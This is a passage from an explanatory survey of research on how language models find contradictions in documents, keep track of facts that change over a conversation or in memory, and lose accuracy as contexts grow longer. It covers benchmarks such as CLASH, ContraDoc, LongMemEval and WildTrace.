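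A model may also stop searching after it finds one contradiction. Tan and colleagues joined pairs of ContraDoc texts into new texts that each contained two planted sentences. They ran GPT-4o several times on each text and combined the sentences it quoted. On average it found 39.3 percent of the planted sentences, but it found both in only 4.6 percent of texts, so it must have found exactly one in about 69 percent.

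In their remedy, redact-and-retry, they delete the sentences the model has quoted and ask again about the remaining text, until the model reports no further contradiction. On the original texts with one planted sentence, this raised the share of planted sentences found from 53.6 to 63.4 percent. But the average number of sentences quoted per text rose from about two to more than six, most of them irrelevant. They then asked the model to discard the sentences that were not inconsistent, which brought the average back to about two but lowered the share of planted sentences found to 57.1 percent.

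### Checking pairs of clauses with CLASH

CLASH, the system by Sami and colleagues for finding clashing rules in policies, discards most pairs using methods that take little compute, then checks the few that remain carefully. The figures in these steps come from its largest test with planted contradictions, which used 100 personnel policies from a local government.

1. CLASH splits the policies into 1,755 clauses, and a model writes a one-sentence summary to go in front of each. The clause "The supervisor shall approve all requests" does not show whether the requests concern leave, overtime or purchases. The model reads a summary of the whole policy and the two clauses on either side, and adds that the clause is about requests for vacation leave.
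2. An embedding model turns each clause and its summary into a list of 768 numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each clause, CLASH retrieves the 50 most similar ones.
3. A model invents a clause that would contradict the original. If the original bans leave during an employee's final two weeks, the invented clause permits it. CLASH then reranks the 50 retrieved clauses and keeps the top 25, which leaves about 31,000 different pairs, or 2 percent of all possible pairs.
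4. GPT-5 mini screens these pairs in batches and keeps any that might plausibly conflict. It kept 490.
5. A stronger model judges each remaining pair separately, with the five clauses before and after each one in view.

The invented clause addresses a weakness of similarity search. A search for similar clauses finds rules on the same subject, and most of these agree with each other. The real contradiction may use different words and come just below the cut-off. For an original clause c, an invented clause h and a candidate x, the score is:

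score(x) = ½ × similarity(c, x) + ½ × similarity(h, x)

A candidate therefore ranks highly if it is about the same subject as the original and also resembles a statement that would contradict it.

The summaries and the reranking helped with different documents. In a second test, on 43 regulations from the University of South Florida, the top 20 results included a correct clause for 98 percent of the planted contradictions with the summaries, up from 74 percent without them. Sami and colleagues highlight this gain, but on the local government's policies the summaries raised the share only from 80 to 81 percent. Reranking with the invented clauses helped more there and brought it to 88 percent. After screening, CLASH kept 92 of the local government's 100 planted contradictions and all 50 of the university's.

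The last step removes most of the false alarms. The table compares verification of the 490 pairs with and without the surrounding clauses.

| Model | Found, pair alone | False alarms, pair alone | Found, with nearby clauses | False alarms, with nearby clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81 | 29 | 76 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3.2 | 77 | 48 | 71 | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74 | 31 | 69 | 14 |
| Phi-4 | 92 | 214 | 65 | 9 |

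Seeing the nearby clauses cut GPT-5.1's false alarms from 29 to 5, but it also missed five more real contradictions. On the university's regulations, its false alarms fell from 29 to 6 and it missed no more real contradictions than before. The nearby clauses helped because an exception or a limit on who a rule covers often appears right beside the rule. They helped Llama 4 Maverick less, as its false alarms on the university's regulations fell only from 46 to 44. Phi-4, a small model, accepted every candidate when it saw only the pair, so its 92 successes in that condition don't show that it could recognize a contradiction.

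The true number of false alarms may be higher. Sami and colleagues do not count a wrong report as a false alarm if either of its clauses closely matches one from a planted contradiction, because planting a clause can create accidental conflicts with others. This rule excluded 184 of the 490 candidates.

Researchers usually summarise such results as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported contradictions that are real) with recall (the share of real ones that the system reports):

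F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5.1 with nearby clauses had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.76 on the local government's policies, for an F1 of 0.84. Its F1 on the university's regulations was 0.87.

Sami and colleagues also tried whole-document prompting, in which a model receives an entire policy and must list every contradiction in it. This method can find only contradictions within a single policy, so they compared it with CLASH on those alone. Whole-document prompting with Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick had F1 scores between 0.20 and 0.23, while CLASH scored between 0.64 and 0.81.

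The low scores came from whole-document prompting raising seven or eight false alarms for every real contradiction it found. It found more than 90 percent of the contradictions, at least as many as CLASH usually does. The comparison is limited because Sami and colleagues give no whole-document score for GPT-5.1, their most precise verifier, and did not put all 100 policies into one prompt.

An older approach uses a classifier trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. When such a classifier replaced the verifier, it reached an F1 of 0.61 on the local government's policies and 0.47 on the university's. It did worse than every language model that saw the nearby clauses, and it almost always missed conflicts over deadlines or who has authority to decide.

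Sami and colleagues found that a verifier agent that could search for further passages did worse than a verifier given a fixed amount of surrounding text, although they had expected it to do better. The agent's F1 scores were 0.69 on the local government's policies and 0.73 on the university's. Neither debates between several models nor teams of specialised agents scored above 0.69 on either set. One reason was that wider searches brought in unrelated material, which the model then used to explain away real conflicts. The extra steps also introduced errors, such as calls to tools that did not exist.

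Detailed instructions for each type of contradiction raised Llama 3.2 3B's F1 score on the local government's policies from 0.11 to 0.53, but lowered GPT-5.1's from 0.84 to 0.82.

### Real contradictions in published rules

Sami and colleagues had written the contradictions into both sets of policies themselves, so they also looked for existing ones. They ran CLASH on the university's original regulations and on 27 volumes of personnel rules from the US Department of Defense, which came to 750 pages and 2,449 clauses. Four models voted on each candidate contradiction, and the researchers checked the shortlist by hand. They confirmed five contradictions, three in the university's regulations and two in the department's rules.

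One of the five is the pair of university rules on grievances for non-permanent employees. The clearest of the other four concerns hiring at the Department of Defense. One volume gives people on a re-employment list priority over military spouses, while another requires managers to select a military spouse who is among the best-qualified candidates. A manager with one vacancy and a qualified applicant from each group cannot follow both rules.

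The other three pairs are less clearly contradictions under the strict test. Two university policies name different forms for the same discrimination report, but a cautious employee could file both. Another regulation requires employees to be in pay status to receive any pay increase, yet guarantees those returning from unpaid leave the mandatory increases they missed. Both rules can hold if employees receive those increases only once they are being paid again. The last pair requires different performance ratings for a bonus, which matters only for an employee who meets one requirement but not the other. All three pairs would still be worth showing to whoever maintains the rules.

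Nobody knows how many contradictions these documents contain, so the five discoveries do not show what share CLASH finds outside tests with planted errors.

### The contradictions models miss

CLASH's verifiers were worse at finding contradictions between documents than within one. On the local government's policies, they found 82 to 94 percent of planted contradictions within a single policy but 55 to 59 percent of those between two policies. Their detection rate was also 12 to 22 percentage points lower for subtle contradictions than for obvious ones. Both gaps were smaller on the university's regulations.

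The verifier caused most of these misses. Of the 24 contradictions that GPT-5.1 failed to report in the local government's policies, it rejected 16 during verification, and the other 8 had dropped out earlier. It rejected most of the 16 because it decided that the two clauses covered different situations. That is the right reason to dismiss a harmless pair, such as separate leave rules for faculty and temporary staff, so a verifier less willing to use it would probably raise more false alarms.

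How often a model finds a contradiction also depends on the type of contradiction. In the test by Li and colleagues that allowed five guesses, GPT-4 found 88 percent of conflicting numbers and 85 percent of direct negations, but only 56 percent of effects that did not fit their causes and 50 percent of inconsistent emotions, such as a rescue team that searches for a missing boy "happily". This may explain why GPT-4 did worse on stories (62 percent) than on Wikipedia articles (82 percent), since emotional inconsistencies were much more common in the stories.

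GPT-4 found 89 percent of contradictions between statements more than four sentences apart and 51 percent of those within a single sentence. Li and colleagues had expected the opposite pattern. They suspect that some types of contradiction were more common at some distances than at others, so we can't conclude from these figures that distance helps.

Kensho reports that the newer models had different weaknesses on FIND. They more often missed structural errors, such as wrong page or figure references, and errors whose evidence appeared late in the document.

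People miss many contradictions too. In a sample of 75 ContraDoc texts that each contained a contradiction, human readers found it in 27 percent and GPT-4 found it in 35 percent. The readers saw each text without highlighting, and Li and colleagues suggest that the readers lost track of details in the longer texts.

### The cost of false alarms

False alarms waste reviewers' time, and they make up a larger share of a model's warnings when real contradictions are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 documents contain a contradiction, and that a model flags contradictory and clean documents at the same rates as GPT-4o did on ContraDoc. It would flag about 38 of the 50 contradictory documents and 379 of the 950 clean ones, so only 9 percent of its warnings would be right. This problem is harder to see on ContraDoc itself because half of its texts are contradictory.

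Pairs of clauses are a more extreme case. The local government's policies had 100 planted contradictions among 1.5 million pairs. A checker that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless pairs would raise about 15,000 false alarms. To raise no more than 100 false alarms, it could wrongly flag only one harmless pair in 15,000.

Low precision also occurs with documents other than personnel rules. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) tested several methods on model specifications, the documents in which AI developers set out how their models should behave. One method asked a model to report inconsistencies directly from groups of related rules. Of the 221 candidates it reported, 3 were valid, or about one in 74. Two methods that gave the model the whole specification found no valid inconsistencies. A common error was to report two passages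 that seemed to conflict without noticing a nearby exception that reconciled them. Including nearby clauses reduced the same error in CLASH.

Some false alarms are acceptable if checking them takes less time than searching without help. Experts told Kensho that reviewing just the tables in a company's annual report takes about four hours. If a third of a model's reports on such a document are useless, as a third of GPT-5's unplanted findings were, a reviewer can probably dismiss them in much less than four hours.

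*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), which estimates that about 3.3 percent of Wikipedia's facts conflict with others, also presents CLAIRE, a tool that highlights suspicious claims and links to the evidence against them. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes on another with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7 percent more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE. The researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, so the editors probably met fewer false alarms than they would in a random article.

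## Do models keep track of facts that change?

Some contradictions have a right answer because the later statement replaces the earlier one. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot to send a parcel to 12 Mill Lane, then changes the address four times, ending with 21 Hill View. The customer has made the destination clear, so a model would be wrong to present the five addresses as an open conflict.

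The model has to follow the customer's last instruction about where to send the parcel, even if other addresses appear more often or later in the text. If the customer adds that the driver found Mill Lane easily last year, the parcel still goes to Hill View, but if the customer says "use the first address after all", it goes to Mill Lane. The model also needs the old addresses in case the customer asks where the parcel was originally going.

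### Long streams of updates

Psychologists call it proactive interference when older information disrupts the recall of newer information. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested about 35 models for it, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Braque" and later "visual art: Pollock". Each category received 3 to 400 values, with the categories mixed at random. The model then had to give the last value of each category.

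Accuracy fell by roughly the same number of points each time the number of updates doubled. The largest models still had fairly high accuracy at 400 updates, although the paper's abstract describes a decline "toward zero". In the next size group, accuracy fell to zero for all but one model.

When there were few updates, most wrong answers were values from just before the last one, like 8 Park Row in the customer's conversation. As the number of updates grew, the wrong values came from further back, and with the most updates, many came from the start of the stream. Models also began to give values that had never appeared.

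In another version, the text stayed the same length and only the number of categories in the question changed. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when the question covered two categories, but it was right less than 5 percent of the time when the question covered all 46. Each category had as many old values in both cases, so much of the difficulty seems to come from looking up many values for one answer.

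Telling models to forget earlier updates raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and errors then clustered on the values just before the instruction. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a question about the current values and an invented reply, then putting the remaining updates in a new message. With this reset, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. But the reset works by making the model disregard everything before it, so it doesn't help someone who also needs the history.

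Only one of the four reasoning models that Wang and Sun tested did better than its ordinary counterpart. But the reasoning models ran out of output space beyond about 100 updates, and all the experiments ended in May 2025.

### Do newer models still return old values?

The test's dataset page, *PI-LLM Bench*, lists GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models that fail in the same way, and reports human accuracy above 99 percent. It gives no scores for individual models. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) gives individual scores for 39 models on a similar test, with up to 300 values in each of 46 categories. The models were asked for either the first or the last value. Average accuracy on the last value fell from 94 percent with 3 values per category to 3 percent with 300. Average accuracy on the first value fell to 25 percent.

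Chattaraj and Raj summarise each model's results as the area under its accuracy curve. The largest possible area is about 188, and dividing a model's area by this maximum gives an average accuracy in which the range from 3 to 30 values counts about as much as the range from 30 to 300.

| Model | Average accuracy, last value | Average accuracy, first value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91% | 95% |
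| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 74% |
| o3 | 41% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 83% |
| o1 | 12% | 99% |

These scores are rough. GPT-5's near-perfect score for first values is hard to reconcile with the 38 percent accuracy that Chattaraj and Raj report for it at 300 values. A low score also doesn't always mean that a model used old information. Of the errors on last values, 56 percent were earlier values from the right category, but in 42.5 percent the model gave no value. It may have abandoned a list of 46 answers partway through. More than 97 percent of all wrong responses gave no sign of uncertainty.

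Newer reasoning models mostly avoid this failure when the question concerns only one changing fact. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a single variable with 256 old values. GPT-4o returned an old value in 32 of 36 attempts, even when it reasoned briefly first, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model were right every time.

Guo and colleagues also wrote 24 purchasing and scheduling problems with constraints that changed during a conversation or log. When given the full history, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 attempts. The other attempts produced no usable answer, so no model showed signs of following an outdated constraint. A current reasoning model should therefore have little trouble with an address that changes four times.

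Smaller models are less dependable, especially when someone mentions an old value again. In one test, dialogues about users' preferences included a reminder that an old preference was no longer current. Qwen2.5 7B still returned the old preference 14.8 percent of the time when the reminder was far from the question, and 36.7 percent when it was close. GPT-4o made no such errors in either case.

Studies disagree about which old values models wrongly give as current. Guo and colleagues found that they were mostly recent ones, and in one test all seven of GPT-4o's wrong answers were one of the two most recent old values. Chattaraj and Raj found that early values intruded most when there were few updates. The choice of models may explain some of the disagreement. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) tested seven small open models on sequences of random tokens. Mistral 7B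 favoured items near the end, while Falcon3-Mamba 7B favoured those near the beginning.

### When no single statement gives the current value

Newer models still fail when they have to work out the current state from a long series of changes. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations in a warehouse with 16 slots, each holding one parcel. An operation might rotate the parcels among three slots, and only operations marked as committed and in production counted. The model had to name the parcel that ended up in one slot, without running code.

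OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 got 18 right and 13 wrong, and reached its output limit on the other 9. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt listed the final contents of the slots.

Guo and colleagues count these mistakes as a form of the same failure, partly because the parcels Opus wrongly named had been in the slot earlier. But with 16 parcels and so many moves, nearly every parcel will have been in every slot, so almost any wrong answer would name a parcel that had been there. One of Opus's mistakes looks more like a slip in a long calculation. Opus traced the parcel backwards correctly through 210 moves, then picked the wrong slot at the next move. An agent that can run code could avoid such slips by replaying the log with a short program.

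### Outdated memories in assistants and agents

Many assistants and agents save facts from one conversation to use in later ones. *LongMemEval* (2024) tests five abilities of chat assistants across many sessions. One is handling knowledge updates, where a user changes something they said earlier. The paper reports substantial drops in performance for both commercial assistants and models that read the whole history. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that memory systems' published overall scores on LongMemEval range from 68 to 85 percent. Those scores combine all five abilities, so a system could score well overall and still rely on outdated facts.

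One part of MemoryAgentBench, a 2025 benchmark by Hu, Wang and McAuley, tests how models handle conflicting facts. The model gets a numbered list of facts, some deliberately false, in which a higher-numbered fact replaces an earlier one on the same subject. Some questions require one fact, and others require a chain of them.

Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, tested models on lists of about 6,000 tokens that included old and new versions of facts, with newer versions numbered higher. Each model first picked out the relevant facts, then answered from them. When given both old and new versions, GPT-4o-mini answered 36 percent of the single-fact questions correctly and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 40 percent. When a simple rule kept only the highest-numbered version, their scores rose to 80 and 68 percent. The prompt for the final answer did not repeat the rule that higher numbers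 win, which may have lowered the scores when both versions were present.

In real conversations, users often change a fact without mentioning everything that depends on it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios of conflicting memories, with contexts of up to 150,000 tokens and three kinds of question. Suppose an assistant has saved that a user lives in Leeds, and the user later mentions settling into a new flat in Lisbon. The first kind of question asks whether the user still lives in Leeds. The second assumes the old fact, such as a request for the quickest route from the user's home in Leeds. The third, such as a request for a nearby dentist, doesn't mention the move, but a good answer depends on it.

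Chao and colleagues found that models often accepted an outdated assumption in a question. Models also had difficulty recognising that one change had made related memories out of date. These conflicts are implicit, so a model has to infer them. For example, if a user moves to a new flat, the dentist saved in memory may be out of date.

### When deleting old facts lowers accuracy

An obvious remedy is to delete outdated facts. Vinayaka tested this on 530 questions, each with about ten saved facts, using GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models answered 56 to 60 percent of the questions correctly with all the facts kept, and 76 to 82 percent when a filter with perfect information deleted the outdated ones.

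A real filter makes mistakes, so Vinayaka changed some of the labels that marked facts as current or outdated and repeated the test on 204 of the questions. Deleting the facts labeled outdated stopped helping once label accuracy fell to about 76 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 67 percent for Haiku and 69 percent for Sonnet. With nearly half the labels wrong, deletion lowered answer accuracy by about 18 points in all three models.

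The filter does much more harm by deleting a current fact than by keeping an outdated one. If it keeps 8 Park Row by mistake, 21 Hill View is still in the text and the model may choose correctly. If it deletes 21 Hill View, the model can't answer correctly except by luck. Vinayaka tested the two mistakes separately in Haiku. At a 20 percent error rate, filtering still raised accuracy by 18 points when the errors left outdated facts in place, but by only about 5 points when they removed current ones.

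A rough calculation shows how many such deletions a filter can afford. On the 204 questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3 percent with all facts kept and 80.4 percent with perfect deletion. Suppose the filter deletes the needed fact in a share q of cases, and the model then always fails. Deletion breaks even when:

(1 − q) × 80.4 = 62.3

This gives q = 22.5 percent. In the experiment, the gain disappeared earlier, at about 18 percent, because the filter also left outdated facts in place.

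Keeping every fact but labelling some as outdated can also lower accuracy. When 61 percent of the labels were correct, GPT-4o-mini scored about 12 points lower than it did with unlabelled facts, because the wrong labels steered it away from the right answer.

These losses came from labels that Vinayaka corrupted at random. Two working filters, one based on rules and one that also consulted a model, never did noticeably worse than keeping everything, although they raised GPT-4o-mini's score by less than one point. The clearest loss from a working filter came on MemoryAgentBench's chained questions, where GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 9 to 4 percent. The model had grouped facts about different subjects together, so the filter treated all but the highest-numbered fact in each group as outdated. When Vinayaka had the model handle each link in the chain separately, filtering raised its score from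 14 to 28 percent. But Vinayaka had refined the prompts on these same questions. On 100 new questions from longer lists, filtering made no clear difference (23 percent against 20).

Memory systems can also delete the wrong facts in practice. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a system in which a model decided, whenever a new fact arrived, whether to keep, rewrite or delete the five most similar stored facts. The model sometimes deleted unaffected facts about other people or things. Afterwards, searches returned no version of 13.3 percent of the facts tested.

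Deletion is more clearly useful for conclusions a system drew from a fact that later proved wrong. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), correcting the original fact but leaving the conclusion in memory gave 90.7 percent accuracy on 462 questions. Removing the conclusion as well raised accuracy to 99.6 percent.

A system can also keep old facts and record when each one was true. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) stores each fact with its source and the period when it was true, and uses explicit rules to decide which value is current. A shop with such a record could send the parcel to Hill View and still say where it was originally going.

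### Early guesses that persist

Sometimes the outdated information is the model's own guess. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split complete requests into parts and revealed them over several turns. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B received a six-part maths problem about the calories in some pastries. It responded to the first part by describing four pastries unrelated to the problem. It understood the later details but kept revising its invented ones alongside them. By the end it had lost track of the request for a total and gave the calories for only the mini blueberry muffin.

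According to *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), the study's general finding is that models commit to early misreadings of incomplete requests and struggle to recover. The model's earlier replies are part of its context, so a wrong guess stays there and conflicts with what the user says later.

Later studies found similar losses. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on clinical questions, presenting the possible answers over several turns. This reduced performance by up to 30 percent on average, and by as much as 65 percent in some models. After first declining to choose an answer, some models switched to correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate, which reached 50 percent. When such a model accepts a suggestion, the user therefore learns almost nothing about whether the suggestion is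 right.

Models can also miss a contradiction when a task spans several turns. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) gave models a document that combined two different research papers. Every model detected this when the questions came with the document. When the questions came in later turns, some leading models missed it and invented answers.

In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report that even frontier models do worse when information arrives over several turns than when it arrives in one message. They reduced the gap in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters by training each one to respond to a gradual conversation as it would to the complete request. The trained models reached 92 to 100 percent of their performance on complete requests. Users can get some of the same benefit by starting a new conversation and putting everything they have said into one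 message. This also removes the model's early guess from the context.

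## How much of the failure is due to length?

Many of the failures described so far got worse as texts grew longer. Length could cause this in three ways. The model may not find the passage it needs. It may find passages less reliably in some parts of the text than in others, which is called position bias. Or it may find the passage but reason worse because the context is long.

Each cause has its own remedy. A search tool would help a model that can't find the leak entry in the pumping station's file, and moving the entry would help a model that neglects the middle of the file. If length itself is the problem, the model needs a shorter file.

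### Facts in the middle

Liu, Lin and colleagues made position bias widely known with *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They gave models a question and a set of documents, and varied the position of the document that contained the answer. Models did best when that document was near the beginning or end, and worst when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance could drop by more than 20 percent, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. The inputs had at most about 6,000 tokens, or roughly 4,300 English words.

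Newer models have mostly overcome the failure to find facts in the middle of long contexts. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend across model release dates and used it to estimate the size of the effect on 30 September 2026. They call a finding expired if this estimate is a fifth or less of the original effect. The failure to find facts mid-context was one of 22 findings that had expired. Another 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

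The rule applies to a trend, so an expired effect can still be strong in some models. DeepSeek's models may be an exception. TechNode's *ByteDance researchers identify cause of inconsistent long-context retrieval in DeepSeek models* (2026) reports that ByteDance researchers traced the inconsistent retrieval to a specific mechanism. But DeepSeek V4 Pro retrieved nearly every decisive passage in the MWE-ECL test, so any such problem does not affect every task.

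Queen and Zou retested each finding in its original setup. For *Lost in the Middle*, that meant inputs of a few thousand tokens and a question with one answer in one place. Their result is therefore weak evidence about a file of several hundred pages, and no evidence about texts in which two passages disagree.

### How full the context window is

Some earlier studies found no dip in the middle, including one with inputs of about 100,000 tokens. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*. They measured length as a share of the context window, because 6,000 tokens fill three quarters of an 8,000-token window but less than 5 percent of a 128,000-token one.

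They tested six open models: the 70B versions of Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3, Mistral Small 24B, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B. Each text contained a short passage at the beginning, middle or end, and irrelevant material filled the rest. The whole text took up between 6 and 100 percent of the window. The researchers measured the dip by comparing accuracy in the middle (M) with accuracy at the first (F) and last (L) positions:

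dip = (F − M) + (L − M)

The dip counts as zero unless accuracy in the middle is lower than at both ends. It was strongest in texts that filled up to half the context window, and faded in longer ones because accuracy at the beginning fell to the level of the middle or lower, while accuracy at the end held steady. If a model scores 90 percent at the beginning, 70 in the middle and 85 at the end, the dip is 35 points (20 plus 15). If the first score falls to 65 percent, the dip is zero, even though the model has got worse.

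When the input nearly fills the context window of one of these models, it therefore makes sense to put the most important document last. This advice may not apply to other models and tasks, since the newer models in Kensho's test more often missed errors whose evidence came late.

Veseli and colleagues also tested whether position affected retrieval or reasoning. Each passage came with two true-or-false questions. In one passage, Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question was whether Julie is younger than Julian. The reasoning question was whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which the model has to infer.

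When models answered the retrieval question correctly, their accuracy on the reasoning question depended much less on the passage's position. Position bias in these models' reasoning therefore came largely from failures to find the passage. Llama 3.3 70B answered 74 percent of reasoning questions correctly when it got the retrieval question right, and 35 percent when it did not.

Even 74 percent is well below the roughly 90 percent the same model averaged on the passages without filler. Length itself may account for some of this gap. But some of the cases counted as successful retrieval were probably failures, because the retrieval question covers only part of the information the reasoning question requires, and a model that guesses will get the retrieval question right about half the time.

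### Short passages are harder to find

A contradiction may depend on a single sentence, so it matters whether models find short passages as easily as long ones. In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) hid relevant passages of three sizes among about 20,000 tokens of documents that resembled the relevant one but did not contain the answer. For a question about a Super Bowl halftime show, the shortest passage was the sentence that named the performers, and the longest was the paragraph around it plus up to four paragraphs on each side.

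Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did worse when the relevant passage was shorter. Position also mattered more for short passages, which the models used best near the beginning. The short passages contained enough information to answer the questions. On biomedical questions, GPT-4o scored 98 percent when given only the short passage and 100 percent when given only the long one.

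Passage length may not fully explain the failure, because the longer passages often repeated the answer. In the biomedical test, the long version gave the location of a genetic variant in database rows and again in a sentence. In Kurfalı and Östling's experiments, repetition made models more likely to choose an answer. The pumping station's leak entry is short and unrepeated, so it would be at a disadvantage whether the cause is length or repetition.

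In *Lost in the Evidence?*, Gabín, Perez and Parapar (2026) repeated earlier experiments with newer models and found that a small set of questions can hide or exaggerate the effect of document order. In systems that search a collection and add the results to the model's context, the effects of order and context size depended strongly on the model and the quality of the search, so findings from idealised experiments did not always hold.

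### Worse reasoning with the evidence in hand

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule out retrieval failures. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then put unrelated essays between them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and accepted only an exact match.

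With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them was 24.2 percent lower than on the short versions. In another task, models were given the values of 50 variables and had to add three of them. At about 7,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 96 percent to below 40 percent for Llama and from 68 percent to below 40 percent for Mistral 7B. Llama's recitation score fell by only 8 percent and Mistral's by only 2 percent.

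A model that can recite a passage on request may still fail to use it when solving a problem. Retrieval was clearly not the trouble in one of the paper's examples, where 25,000 spaces separated the question from a problem stating that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. The model wrote that x2 equals 100, then concluded that it could not work out x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

### Attention dilution

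One possible reason why length harms reasoning is attention dilution. As a model processes a token, it scores the tokens before it for relevance and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. These weights determine how much each earlier token contributes. A token's weight is proportional to e (about 2.718) raised to the power of its score. If one token scores 8 points higher than n others that all have the same score, then:

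weight = e^8 / (e^8 + n)

Since e^8 is about 2,981, the token gets most of the weight when there are 1,000 other tokens but very little when there are 100,000. The last column of the table shows the score lead needed to keep its weight at 75 percent.

| Other tokens | Weight with a lead of 8 | Lead needed for 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 23% | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 3% | 12.6 |
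| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 14.9 |

Real models can partly avoid dilution because the lead a relevant token needs in attention score grows slowly with text length. A text 100 times as long requires only 4.6 more points. Models can also learn to give most irrelevant tokens very low scores. Each layer has many attention heads that calculate their weights separately, so some can specialise in finding relevant passages. A model that reasons before it answers can copy a passage into its reasoning and work from the copy.

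Some designs reduce the number of tokens that share the attention weight. *WildTrace* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions models that attend to the whole text only in selected layers, and others that compress earlier text. Compression may, however, discard the one detail that matters.

Dilution does not explain all the losses that Du and colleagues measured. In one experiment, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, though the masked tokens still separated the two. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with no gap and with a gap of 30,000 masked tokens.

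| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, masked gap | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, masked gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School maths | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Exam questions | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Here only the distance between the evidence and the question changed. Du and colleagues connect the losses to earlier research that attributes such losses to training, where some positions and distances are much more common than others.

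They also tried putting the blank space first, with the evidence right before the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 percent in Llama and 17 percent in Mistral. The models could attend to the blanks, so dilution may have contributed. The experiments therefore show harm from distance and from extra tokens, but none removed both at once to test whether length alone is harmful.

The paper's abstract reports losses of 13.9 to 85 percent across five models, which overstates the problem for the stronger ones. With up to 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of the four tasks. Gemini 2.0 lost at most 11 points and did better on school maths with the blanks than without them.

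A Claude model's score on the exam questions fell by 67.6 percentage points, to 14.6 percent (the paper calls the model 3.5 in one place and 3.7 in another). Random guessing among four options would score 25 percent, so many of its replies probably contained no usable answer. The researchers did not test whether the three commercial models could recite the evidence.

Du and colleagues improved accuracy by shortening the context. They had Mistral copy out the relevant text, then solve the problem in a new prompt that contained only the copy and the question. On school maths with 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on two sets of questions from RULER, a standard long-context test. The method works only if the model can identify the relevant text.

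### Scattered evidence in real documents

WildTrace tests newer models on evidence that was in the documents from the start. It has 481 questions about 214 long texts, including technical incident reports and little-known novels. Each answer depends on several passages, and Chen and colleagues rejected questions that a model could answer without the document or from a single clue.

One question asks the model to compare two episodes in a novel of about 950,000 tokens. In both, missing letters make an innocent character look guilty. About a tenth of the way in, an aunt burns letters that would have cleared a young sailor. After about another 70 percent of the novel, a marriage certificate clears a woman whose husband's letters had failed to reach her. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the two explanations separate and earned 96.7 percent of the credit, while Qwen3.7-Plus merged them into a single misunderstanding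 and earned 36.7 percent.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the highest overall score of the 18 systems, at 75.3 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 72.6 percent and GPT-5.5 at 71.0 percent. The differences between these three are within the margin of error. MiniMax M2.7 had the lowest score, 28.9 percent, partly because it has a smaller context window and got no credit for documents that did not fit. The tests did not include GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5, two of the more recent models that Queen and Zou used.

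Most systems scored highest on the shortest documents, but the leading systems' scores fell gradually and were still fairly good near a million tokens. Some scores rose from one length to the next longer one. The documents and questions differed between lengths, so the decline is only a rough measure of the effect of length.

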